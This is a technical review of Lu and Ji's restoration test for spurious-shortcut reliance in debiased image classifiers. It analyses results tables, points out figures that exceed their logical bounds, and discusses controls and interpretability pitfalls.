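The table gives results for eight ResNet-50 models, averaged over five runs. SpuCoDogs links small dogs to indoor scenes and big dogs to outdoor ones. Balanced retraining starts again from ImageNet weights and trains on balanced groups, while DFR retrains only the last layer. Lu and Ji adapted the bottom four methods to target the association. The first three columns give worst-group accuracy before and after restoration, in percent, and the others give the rise in shortcut errors, in percentage points.

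| | Waterbirds, accuracy | CelebA, accuracy | SpuCoDogs, accuracy | Waterbirds, errors | CelebA, errors | SpuCoDogs, errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 11.8 → 4.5 | 36.7 → 13.9 | 33.4 → 2.0 | 35.9 | 17.2 | 32.0 |
| Balanced retraining | 50.3 → 47.3 | 80.6 → 77.9 | 77.4 → 75.2 | −7.0 | 9.8 | −10.0 |
| Group-DRO | 64.0 → 55.3 | 82.6 → 58.9 | 85.6 → 74.8 | 17.6 | 12.3 | −4.3 |
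| DFR | 81.3 → 72.1 | 81.7 → 57.2 | 86.0 → 74.6 | 38.2 | 15.6 | 15.6 |
| NegGrad+ | 38.9 → 10.7 | 81.8 → 46.1 | 70.6 → 34.4 | 37.0 | 19.0 | 34.4 |
| SCRUB | 28.3 → 8.4 | 57.2 → 24.4 | 55.8 → 10.0 | 38.4 | 19.8 | 44.4 |
| SalUn | 20.6 → 7.8 | 82.8 → 53.9 | 68.0 → 23.6 | 39.4 | 17.7 | 40.3 |
| SSD | 36.8 → 16.7 | 81.1 → 33.3 | 64.6 → 43.6 | 42.6 | 21.4 | 20.5 |

Output scores and restoration results conflict most clearly on CelebA. Before the restoration test, NegGrad+ and SSD have almost the same worst-group accuracy as balanced retraining, but restoration lowers their accuracy by 36 and 48 points, respectively, compared with 3 for the balanced model.

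Probes don't reveal this difference. A probe for gender within each hair-colour class scored 77.6% on the ordinary CelebA model and averaged 77.4% on the models meant to rely less on gender. On SpuCoDogs the figures were 95.1% and 95.2%. Lu and Ji's summary of the probes leaves out balanced retraining, so it doesn't show how readable the attribute is in the model that best resisted restoration.

The size of a fall in worst-group accuracy can also mislead. On Waterbirds, the ordinarily trained model loses 7.3 points, less than the Group-DRO model, because its accuracy started at only 11.8%. Its 36-point rise in shortcut errors is more informative.

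Some of the figures are also inconsistent. With two classes, every error on a conflicting image is a shortcut error, so the shortcut error rate can't exceed 100% minus worst-group accuracy. After restoration on Waterbirds, DFR has a worst-group accuracy of 72.1%, which limits the shortcut error rate to 27.9%, but the reported rate is 55.4%. DFR on SpuCoDogs and balanced retraining on CelebA also exceed their limits, by smaller amounts. Lu and Ji's suggestion that DFR often disconnects the head from the shortcut is therefore uncertain. The figures for the four adapted methods don't have this problem.

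They also tested skin-lesion photographs from ISIC 2019, after adding date stamps more often to melanomas than to other lesions. Restoration lowered DFR's worst-group accuracy by 31.8 points and SSD's by 17.9. With Group-DRO and NegGrad+, it mainly made the model label more stamped photographs of other lesions as melanoma. Balanced retraining was again largely stable.

### What restoration proves

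For a two-class model, let $w$ be the difference between the head's two columns. Restoration changes the score by

$$\beta\,\big(u_c^\top(h-\mu_c)\big)\,(w^\top u_c).$$

If the head doesn't respond to the direction, $w^\top u_c$ is zero and there is no effect. A strong effect therefore proves that the head responds to movement along $u_c$, but not that the model was relying on the shortcut, because other parts of the representation may have been cancelling that response.

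For example, suppose the average representations of waterbirds and landbirds are $(2,0)$ and $(-2,0)$. A water background adds $(0.5,0.5)$, a land background subtracts it, and the score is the first number minus the second. The background then has no effect on the score. But step 2 of the test halves the first number, so the association direction becomes proportional to $(1,2)$. Restoration adds $(0.6,1.2)$ to the representation of every image on water and lowers its score by 0.6, so the test has created a dependence on the background that the model didn't have. This dependence is opposite to the shortcut, so it makes conflicting images easier to classify. Something similar could explain why shortcut errors fell after balanced retraining on two datasets.

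Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe a related problem in language models. An experiment that copies part of a network's internal state from one input to another can activate a pathway that was dormant on both inputs. Suppose two inputs have states $(1,0)$ and $(-1,0)$, and only the second number affects the output. Copying the whole first state into the second doesn't change the output. Copying only the part along the diagonal turns $(-1,0)$ into $(0,1)$, which does change the output.

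Lu and Ji's direction is less exposed to this problem because it comes from a difference between averages. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) found that inflated effects come largely from training a direction to have the largest possible effect. In one small language model, such a direction moved the answer three times as far as replacing the whole input did. They recommend copying the whole state as a reference, since that involves no learning and shows what the network itself produces.

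Lu and Ji's controls replace the association direction with others. The figures are average falls in worst-group accuracy, in points.

| | Waterbirds | CelebA | SpuCoDogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association direction | 16.5 | 32.2 | 28.3 |
| Direction from shuffled attribute labels | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| Random direction | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Direction that separates the classes | 18.0 | 24.0 | 28.0 |

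The random control is easy to pass because a random direction among 2,048 dimensions hardly overlaps with the head. The class direction is a harder comparison, and it lowers accuracy about as much as the association direction does. But it raises shortcut errors by at most 2.5 points on any of the three datasets, while the association direction raises them by 18 to 36 points. This difference is the best evidence that the test detects something specific to the shortcut.

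The result still depends on the class direction. On CelebA, the average fall was 38.7 points when Lu and Ji left the class-separating part in the association direction, but 1.9 points when they removed it completely. One possible explanation is that the shortcut works by making a blond man look like someone with dark hair. Another is that the blond men in the photographs have darker hair than the blond women, in which case the direction partly measures hair colour.

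The test has no baseline for how much the attribute normally affects the model. Lu and Ji could paste the same bird onto the other background and measure how much the score changes. For the skin lesions, they already ran every test image with and without the stamp. If restoration moves the score more than the real change does, the excess comes from the amplification. This is a practical concern because of the size of $\beta$. At $\beta=0.25$, the average fall on CelebA was only 4.2 points.

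A model can also pass the test while its representation still contains the shortcut. Lu and Ji froze the layers of their NegGrad+ models and retrained the head on both normal and restored representations. On Waterbirds, restoration had sharply raised the shortcut error rate with the old head, but with the new head it lowered the rate from 28.5% to 23.3%. On CelebA, the new head also resisted restoration, but worst-group accuracy on normal images fell from 81.8% to 50.6%. Lu and Ji did not test Fast Model Debias or single-weight editing, but both methods change only the head in their main experiments, so a developer who later trains a new head on biased data could bring the shortcut back.
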